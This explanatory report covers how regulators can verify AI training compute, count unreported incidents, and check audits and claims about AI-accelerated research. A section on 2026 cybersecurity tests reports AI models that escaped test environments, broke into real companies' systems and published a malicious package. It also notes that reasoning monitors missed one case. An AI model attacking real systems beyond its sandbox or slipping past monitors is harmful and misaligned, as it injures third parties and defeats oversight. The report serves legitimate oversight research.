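The same reading is therefore consistent with a run above or below the EU's threshold. Electricity readings are much better for ruling out large runs. If the site had used only 3 million kilowatt-hours, its chips could have run for a combined total of at most 2.5 million hours at 1.2 kilowatts each. Even at 100 percent utilisation, which no real training run achieves, they would have done 8.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, too few for that site alone to have trained a model above the threshold. The inspector would need to know the type of chip and the arithmetic, because a newer chip does more operations per kilowatt-hour and 8-bit arithmetic would double the maximum.

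Electricity readings can also help check claims that chips were idle. Suppose the company reports that 1,000 of the 5,000 chips were idle throughout, and that an idle chip accounts for 0.4 kilowatts. The site should then have used 8.64 million kilowatt-hours. A reading of 10.08 million would be 17 percent higher, enough to justify a visit. However, an electricity meter cannot show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

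The energy reading has to come from a meter. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's "known or estimated energy consumption", and it lets developers who don't know the figure estimate it from the computing they used. If a developer multiplies its GPU-hours by 1.4 to estimate the energy, an inspector who divides by 1.4 will get the developer's original figure back, whether or not it was correct. The electricity company's records would avoid this problem.

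A regulator can compare the developer's two estimates of training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's architecture, but this check has a similar weakness. The developer supplies the inputs for both, so Erben and colleagues accept that the comparison cannot detect fraud. A developer that understates its chip hours and its training data by the same proportion will produce two estimates that agree. Honest estimates often disagree, so Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as evidence of non-compliance only if it was implausibly large, such as more than a factor of ten. If the gap is smaller, the regulator can ask for the inputs.

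### Cloud providers' records

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses so that they can send a bill. Erben and colleagues, drawing on work by Heim and colleagues (2024), suggest that regulators compare these records with the developer's report.

The records can also give clues about the type of work. A customer that uses thousands of chips for weeks, all linked by a fast network, is probably training a large model. The cloud company can also look at the traffic between chips, because training requires them to exchange updates constantly, while answering users' questions usually needs less traffic between servers. This evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning, which can look like serving users because the model spends much of the time generating answers.

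A provider's bill shows the most computing a customer could have used there. A developer that reserves 5,000 chips for a year pays for 43.8 million chip-hours, about six times what the 60-day run requires. The developer may have used the rest to serve customers or run other experiments, or left the chips idle. Activity data from the chips can narrow the range of possible use, but Erben and colleagues think a precise figure would require several kinds of data.

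One provider's records may also cover only part of a run. Suppose the developer rents 3,000 of its 5,000 chips from one company and 2,000 from another. At 40 percent utilisation, the first company's records indicate 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second's 4.1 × 10²⁴. Each is below the EU's threshold, but the total is above it. The regulator would need to know that both sets of records exist and obtain them.

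Records from a cloud company are less useful when the developer belongs to the same business. Google DeepMind's parent company, for example, is also a large cloud provider. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Google DeepMind and four other developers each use, whoever owns the chips. These estimates could help an auditor notice that a company's log recorded far too little computation, but Epoch AI works from outside the companies and cannot see individual jobs.

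European regulators also face a legal obstacle because about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, according to figures cited by Erben and colleagues. The European Commission would have to apply EU law abroad or cooperate with other governments, particularly that of the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead ask their cloud companies for records and submit them voluntarily as proof of compliance. A developer with accurate figures would have little to lose by asking, but one that had under-reported would presumably not ask. Assigning a high default value to any developer without such records would give both a reason to obtain them.

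### Looking for undeclared training runs

All these checks begin with a company the regulator already knows about. To find others, regulators could require cloud companies to identify any customer with access to more than a set amount of computing, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. A 2023 US executive order called for a limited version of this, in which American cloud companies would identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models and report the training to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

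The same order required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. Erben and colleagues suggest that European regulators could use a similar rule to map large clusters and add data on large chip sales. But the threshold would need to be much lower. The 5,000 H100s in the example can pass 10²⁵ FLOP in two months, yet their combined peak is 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about a twentieth of the American threshold.

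Governments could also use satellite images or data on energy use to look for large clusters. Erben and colleagues see this as a last resort against companies suspected of persistent fraud, because it is intrusive. It might reveal a large building with a substantial power supply, but not what the chips inside were computing.

Regulators could also use a finished model's test scores to estimate how much compute went into it. This needs no confidential data from the developer. But training methods keep improving, so an estimate based on last year's models will tend to be too high. The method could identify models worth asking about, but it would be poor evidence that a company had broken a reporting rule.

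An employee may notice an undeclared run that none of these methods detects. The AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues suggest considering additional protection for staff at AI developers and cloud companies.

### Chips that record their own work

A company that controls its own log could leave jobs out of it. Some researchers therefore suggest that the chip or a separate device make the record. Shavit (2023) proposed that each AI chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in its memory. The developer would keep enough information about its training runs to show an inspector how it had produced those parameters.

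An inspector would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a company used 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for an undeclared run, and each of those 5,000 saved a snapshot, an inspector who picked 60 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. This works only if the inspector can choose from all the company's chips, so Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory to their owners.

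Part of the hardware for this exists. Nvidia's H100 can produce a digitally signed report that identifies the chip and its firmware, which lets a customer confirm that a remote chip is genuine. The report does not count operations or describe a training run. As of 2025, Erben and colleagues thought the technology for Shavit's full system was not available and would require a joint effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers.

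A separate device could record the traffic on the network cables between chips. A company could not change the record by altering the chip's software, and a regulator could add the device to chips already in use. The device would have to keep up with very fast connections without exposing trade secrets, and inspectors would still have to look for cables it does not monitor.

Much of the recent work is on the narrower task of confirming that chips are only running approved models, not training new ones. A verifier can repeat a random sample of the work and compare the outputs. Another method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the data, that a computer did a calculation correctly. Researchers have built prototypes of both, but producing a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

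Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into the narrower task of confirming that chips did no training. Checking how much training took place is probably harder, but it would allow training to continue up to an agreed number of FLOP. A regulator that uses a compute threshold needs this harder check, because confirming that some chips did no training does not show how much the others did. Approved models can also generate training data for new ones, and the European Commission counts that computation when the data are private.

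*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) reports that none of these tools was ready to enforce an international agreement in December 2026. The survey's author is not an expert and relied heavily on AI for the research. A treaty that paused training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. With working verification tools, the data centres could start serving customers again while the pause continued.

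## Counting incidents

A company can log every hour that its chips run, but no instrument counts how often its AI systems do harm. Somebody has to notice each incident, recognise that a law covers it and send in a report. The number that reaches the regulator is therefore:

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected × share recognised as reportable × share reported

An incident is reportable if the law requires the company to notify an authority of it. Suppose an AI company's products cause 100 reportable incidents in a year. Staff or users notice 30 percent of them, which is the detection rate. The company recognises half of those as reportable and reports 80 percent of those it recognises. The regulator therefore receives 100 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12 reports.

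The next year, the company installs better monitoring software and the detection rate doubles to 60 percent. It now reports 24 incidents, although its products are as safe as before. Even if it had also fixed enough faults to prevent a third of the incidents, its count would still have risen from 12 to 16. A competitor that dismissed its monitoring staff would report fewer incidents and appear to be getting safer.

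### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Two separate lists of incidents can give an estimate of the true total. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They tag the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose a company's monitoring software finds 40 incidents, users report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Users reported 12 of the 40 incidents that the software found, or 30 percent. If they also noticed 30 percent of all the other incidents, their 30 reports are 30 percent of the total:

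total ≈ 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither list.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is often untrue, because dramatic failures are easier to notice and so more likely to be on both lists. Suppose 50 of the 100 incidents are obvious and 50 are subtle. The software finds 30 obvious ones and 10 subtle ones, while users find 25 and 5. The lists still contain 40 and 30 incidents, but the expected overlap is now 15 obvious incidents and 1 subtle one. The estimate is 40 × 30 / 16 = 75, a quarter too low.

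The estimate can also be too high. If the software mostly watches AI agents that write code, while users mostly complain about medical advice, the overlap might be only 6 and the estimate would be 200. The estimate also rises if staff don't realise that a complaint and an alert concern the same incident. When the overlap is small, chance can also shift the estimate substantially, since an overlap of 9 would give a total of 133 and an overlap of 15 would give 80.

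Estimates of AI incidents seem more likely to be too low than too high, because some failures are almost impossible for either source to find, such as a wrong answer that the user believed and the software did not flag. A regulator could reasonably treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Patient harm in American hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how many incidents go unreported, because researchers can read patients' medical records and count cases of harm themselves. The Inspector General of the US health department did this for a national sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Investigators then asked the hospitals for any incident reports on the same events.

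All 189 hospitals surveyed for HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) had an incident reporting system, but those systems captured only about 14 percent of harmful events. Hospital administrators said staff had not thought another 61 percent of the events were reportable. Staff usually reported events like the remaining 25 percent, administrators said, but had not done so in these cases.

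By the administrators' account, staff recognised 39 of every 100 harmful events as reportable and reported 14 of those 39, or 36 percent. The administrators were explaining other people's omissions afterwards and had no separate category for harm that nobody noticed, so the figures show that recognition was a serious problem but do not give a detection rate.

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 patient records. Nurses and pharmacists searched the records for clues called triggers, such as an order for an antidote, and doctors then checked whether the patient had been harmed. This method found 354 events, while software that scanned discharge codes found 35 and the hospitals' voluntary reports included 4.

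The three hospitals had invested heavily in safety, so a lack of interest probably does not explain the four reports. The institute that developed the trigger method helped fund the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute, but the Inspector General's results support the same conclusion. The published counts add up to exactly 393, the total for all three methods, so they show no overlap and the two-list formula cannot be applied to them.

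The Inspector General repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49 percent of harmful events, compared with 86 percent ten years earlier, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). Some of that improvement may come from a change in counting, because the earlier figure covered only incident reporting systems and the later one also included other kinds of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals found 54 percent of the events they captured through reviews of medical records and 40 percent through real-time monitoring of patients.

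Fierce Healthcare also reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. This is a bad sign for AI laws that cover only the worst incidents, because their drafters might hope such incidents are too serious to miss.

Hospitals also failed to report most of the captured events that they were required to report. Of the 94 captured events in the sample, 15 met federal or state reporting requirements, and hospitals reported 5 of those. Two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths. Fifteen events are too few to give a precise reporting rate, but an earlier study by the same office found a lower one. In that study, hospitals were required to report 35 of 293 harmful events to their states and reported 3.

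Some incidents went unreported because staff misread the rules. One hospital did not report an infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it. The Inspector General's doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission, so the hospital should have reported it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* recommends that federal agencies agree on a common list of definitions, because hospitals often missed events by defining harm too narrowly.

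### Crashes that carmakers do not hear about

Vehicle crashes are much easier to notice than hospital infections, but the manufacturer may not notice them itself. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars. The rule also covers "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. A company must report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

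Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 driver-assistance systems from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85 percent of the total, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The next highest manufacturer reported 99, and nine reported fewer than 10. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company over a mobile connection, and the company listed this data as the source for 83 percent of its reports.

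NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good data transmission may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. A company without it may have to wait for the owner to call. This can explain only part of Tesla's lead. About 415 of Tesla's reports, or 17 percent, came from other sources, and that is still four times the next highest total. Tesla drivers may also use the system more, but NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars travel, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

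A company can collect plenty of data and still miss fatal crashes. In early 2024, Ford cars using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The data Ford was receiving from its cars did not include whether the airbags had deployed. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* recounts that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB investigators. The car in Philadelphia had called the emergency services automatically, but the data Ford received did not show that BlueCruise was on.

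Companies must report the most serious crashes to NHTSA within five days of receiving notice of them. Ford could therefore meet the deadline even when it learned of a death a month late. Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able to monitor their cars to be required to identify crashes as well as report them. NTSB (2026) went further and recommended that new cars with Level 2 systems be required to notify the manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer has to report.

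### Incident duties in AI laws

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three of them:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
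- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists a fourth kind of incident, in which a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

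The report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must give the incident's date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, has a shorter deadline. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply, turns that phrase into numbers of days:

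| Rule | Deadline | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The same |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident |
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
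| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU code, death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code, other serious harm | 15 days | The same |

California's 24-hour notice goes to an authority that can act on the danger, such as the police, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

Each of these deadlines starts when the developer learns of the incident. A company that reads its logs each night may have to file a report within days, while one that never reads them may never have to file. Wagner found the same gap in the American rules on releases of hazardous chemicals.

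If the reporting deadline started on the date of the incident, a company that found a six-month-old incident would already have broken the law, so it would have a strong reason to say nothing. Starting the deadline at discovery therefore makes sense, but only if a separate rule requires the company to look for incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. The EU's code of practice suggests searching news reports, social media and incident databases, and giving users and other companies a way to report problems. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they identify incidents. They can face penalties for breaking their framework, but they decide how thorough a search to commit to in it.

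California also lets members of the public report incidents through the same online portal that developers use. This gives the state a second list to compare with the companies' own, but the two might hardly overlap because outsiders are unlikely to see most of what happens inside a laboratory.

The portal's public page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, does not give the number of reports received. The state will start publishing anonymized yearly summaries in 2027, so in late 2026 its publications did not show whether any developer had filed a report. If the first count is zero, readers will not be able to tell whether there were no incidents, nobody found any, or the definitions were too narrow to cover them.

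### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026, several AI models broke into real companies' computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and accessed Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later, and found its cases only because of OpenAI's disclosure.

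Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Within a day, it had found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest incident dated from April. In all three, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

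In the most serious case for the victim, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

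Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The public software repository had automatically removed the malicious package, but the removal had not led anyone to Anthropic. Without the company's own search, probably none of these incidents would have been detected.

The search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August, in a further set of runs with internet access, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which are written records of what a model did. Software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as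 serious.

The first search found three incidents, the second found four, and three were on both lists, so the two-list formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. This is weak evidence that there were only four. The same company did both searches and used AI to read the transcripts each time, and it already knew about all four incidents when it began the second. An incident that was hard to recognise in one search would probably have been hard to recognise in the other.

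Anthropic's tests of its monitoring tools give a specific reason for concern. Some of these tools read a model's written reasoning to look for dangerous behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated, but they would have caught the other cases. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in every case, including Mythos 5.

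Other companies have since disclosed incidents, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another from its own tests of Mythos 5. Each company's total depends partly on how carefully it searched.

SB 53 probably would not have required Anthropic to report any of its four incidents. The company disclosed no deaths or injuries and found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done, and the damage was far below $1 billion. If the law had covered the January break-in, Anthropic could have reported it in late August, about seven months after the event, and still met the 15-day deadline.

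### Flight recorders and event logs

Anthropic could search for old incidents because it had kept the transcripts. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires something similar for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes, so that companies can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Article 12 does not apply to a general-purpose model by itself.

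The closest familiar example is the flight data recorder in an airliner, which continuously saves measurements such as altitude, speed and the positions of the controls. Investigators use it to reconstruct what happened in a crash. The recorder does not alert anyone to a problem, so an incident that the pilots do not report may be found only if someone checks the data. Many airlines do this after ordinary flights, using software that looks for events such as an approach to the runway that was too fast.

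A log is useful only if it records the right data. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 12 of the Act requires logs to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act states the log's purpose but largely leaves its contents to the developer.

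Two crashes of Ford cars show the problem with that freedom. The BlueCruise module in the Philadelphia car saved only two seconds of data from before the crash, too little for investigators to work out how a vehicle ahead had been moving. The module in the San Antonio car saved no data from the crash. Police could not read the data without Ford's help, and Ford had to get a special tool from a supplier. American rules set a standard for most of the basic crash data in a car's recorder, but they do not require any data on whether a Level 2 system was on.

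Logs can also preserve a system's mistakes. In Philadelphia, the module that monitored the driver recorded that she was attentive throughout the five seconds before the crash, but the NTSB concluded that she was distracted. The module had also saved a photograph of her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. If it had recorded only that she was attentive, investigators would have had much less reason to doubt it. An AI system's log should therefore include the actions it took and the responses it received, as well as the model's explanation of them.

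Companies also have to keep the record long enough. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and recorded over the event before anyone stopped it. The AI Act generally requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, so a company that deleted its records after exactly six months might never have found it.

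### Counts that depend on a cause

Even with a complete log, a company may have to decide whether its AI system caused a harm. Suppose a patient dies after a chatbot advises waiting a week before seeing a doctor. The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the patient would have survived with earlier treatment. The company has to make that judgement itself, and it has an interest in concluding that the chatbot did not cause the death.

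New York's layoff notices suggest how badly such a question can work. Large employers in the state must generally give 90 days' notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a checkbox for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. Employers that tick it must name the technology. The National Law Review reports that after a little more than a year, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed technology.

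This result is hard to believe. If technology had contributed to even 5 percent of the layoffs and all 160 companies had answered accurately, the chance that none of them ticked the box would be 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. Some employers may have feared bad publicity. Others may have thought the question did not apply to them, because its wording is ambiguous.

Descriptions of the form show how much interpretations can differ. The National Law Review describes the question as whether technology "contributed" to the layoffs. TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are Due to AI* uses the stricter test of whether the cuts were "due to" technology. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) use the looser phrase "related to" in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*.

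Suppose a company has 1,000 staff who each answer 100 calls a day. Business declines and calls fall by 10 percent, to 90,000 a day. The company also installs AI software that answers a fifth of the remaining calls. It now needs 720 staff, so it dismisses 280. The software contributed, but a manager could honestly attribute the layoffs to the decline in business.

A company asked how many jobs it lost to AI could give more than one correct answer. For example, a company might lay off 280 people after adopting AI software during a decline in business. Without the software, it would have laid off 100, so the software seems to account for 180 layoffs. But without the decline, the software alone would have led to 200. The two figures answer slightly different questions, and the company could choose to report the lower one.

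NHTSA avoids much of this difficulty in its crash rule. A carmaker has to determine only whether the driving system was on in the 30 seconds before a crash, not whether it caused the crash. New York could similarly ask employers whether, in the past year, they had introduced software that did part of the work of the people they were dismissing. Some would have to answer yes even though the software had nothing to do with the layoffs, but an inspector could check their answers against purchase records.

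## Who checks the reported number

Regulators often leave verification to private auditors. In most industries the firm chooses and pays its own auditor, so it can hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the findings.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court order had required many highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

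The written rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing a false report. The regulator could fine or close a plant that broke the limits.

Nobody trusted the audit reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and some auditors and plants claimed that a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

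The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
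- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors that they might.

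Under the ordinary system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very low figure would have looked suspicious. The new system reduced false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants where the researchers had placed it than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

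About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants that had been under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. If it were 100 milligrams per litre for one pollutant, the fall would be 21 milligrams per litre. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most. Accurate reports put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

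### Four changes at once

The researchers introduced the changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support each other. Without repeat visits, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring auditors business. An auditor whose fee did not cover laboratory tests would have a reason to skip them.

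This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test the parts separately. A regulator that adopted only random assignment, for example, could not assume that false readings would fall by 80 percent.

The evidence about pay is indirect. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who started taking proper measurements spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher than the old price. On average, the auditor would have earned more by keeping the higher fee and inventing the readings, so the money alone is unlikely to explain the change. The researchers also found signs that the accuracy payments improved reporting in the second year, but they did not assign those payments at random, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

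The effect would probably be smaller where auditors are already fairly accurate, or where regulators can send observers to the tests, as they can at American power plants.

### Monitors that run one day in six

Even an honest auditor can measure only what happens during the visit. Plants in both halves of the Gujarat experiment knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have run their pollution controls more carefully on those days.

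The economist Eric Zou looked for this kind of behaviour in the United States in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021). Many American monitors for airborne particles collect a sample only once every six days, because staff have to fit a filter and later weigh it. The EPA publishes the sampling calendar in advance. Zou used satellite readings of haze to compare monitored and unmonitored days. A satellite is a poor substitute for a ground-level monitor, but it passes over every day, and its errors should not depend on the EPA's calendar.

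Particle pollution was about 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The difference was larger when a city was at greater risk of breaking the limit. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that officials helped lower the readings.

The resulting error is small but could change a finding of compliance. If pollution is 100 units on each of five unmonitored days and 98.4 on the monitored one, the true average is 99.7 and the recorded average is 1.3 percent too low. With the same error, a city with a true average of 12.1 micrograms per cubic metre would record about 11.9 and appear to meet a limit of 12. The EPA could prevent this by keeping the sampling dates secret or by using monitors that run every day.

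### Test conditions and ordinary use

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million of its diesel cars recognised the conditions of the official laboratory emissions test, whatever its date, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some models released up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's instruments were working properly. The discrepancy came to light after researchers from West Virginia University put portable instruments in cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

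A test can also be misleading without any cheating. Since 2021, new cars in the European Union have had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance travelled. In 2024 the European Commission published results for cars registered in 2021. Compared with the official test, petrol and diesel cars used about 20 percent more fuel, and plug-in hybrids released about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide.

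Plug-in hybrids have a battery and an engine, and their official fuel consumption depends on an assumption about how much of their distance drivers cover on electricity. If that assumption is wrong, the official figure can be wrong even when the laboratory measures the engine perfectly. Suppose a car burns 6 litres per 100 kilometres when its engine is running. If the test assumes that it covers 80 percent of its distance on electricity, its official consumption is 1.2 litres per 100 kilometres. If drivers rarely charge it and cover only 30 percent on electricity, it uses 4.2 litres, or 3.5 times as much.

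Road data cannot fully replace the laboratory test, however. Every model follows the same sequence of speeds in the test, so a buyer can compare two cars fairly. On the road, one model may use more fuel because its owners drive faster. A regulator needs the test to compare designs and the on-board meter to find out how much fuel people burn on the road.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

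AI developers and outside researchers are now trying to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. This is harder to define than litres of fuel, because there is no agreed unit. A large speed-up would give governments and safety researchers less time to prepare for each new model.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures. They recommend using several together, because each has its own weaknesses.

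The simplest method is to test AI models on research tasks. But existing tests mostly cover programming, and a model that does well on them may save less time in a real company, where people have to explain the task and check the result.

A controlled trial comes closer to ordinary work. Researchers allow AI on some tasks, forbid it on others, and compare how long the tasks take. METR (2026) found a growing problem with its own trials. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they left some tasks out because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so the trials underestimate its benefit.

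Surveys are cheaper, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the work's value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR suspected that even these were too high. METR (2026) also reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR found that this survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

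Researchers can count output instead. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this that AI coding tools had at least doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before. An AI system that takes 200 lines to do what a person did in 100 would double the count without doing any more research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

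Financial records leave less room for misjudgment but are harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the capital share, the part of research spending that goes to things like computing rather than staff. It should rise if AI takes over researchers' work, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. They recommend that governments collect such figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

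### Anthropic's figure of 26 percent

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic produced the figure itself by using a classifier to sort its internal work, so the figure depends on what counts as leading.

Suppose a company has 100 research projects. An AI model writes most of the code in 60 of them, also designs the experiments in 26, and chooses the research question in 8. The company could reasonably report that AI leads 60, 26 or 8 percent of its projects. If the 26 were small projects that used 5 percent of the company's computing, it could also report 5 percent.

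None of these percentages measures how much AI speeds up research. If an AI model did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74 percent as long, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. If the model led only minor projects that nobody would otherwise have started, the important ones would finish no sooner. AI could also double every researcher's speed without leading any project.

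Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check figures like this one. It promises them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR did the first detailed assessment. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment.

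METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It also reviewed internal studies of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

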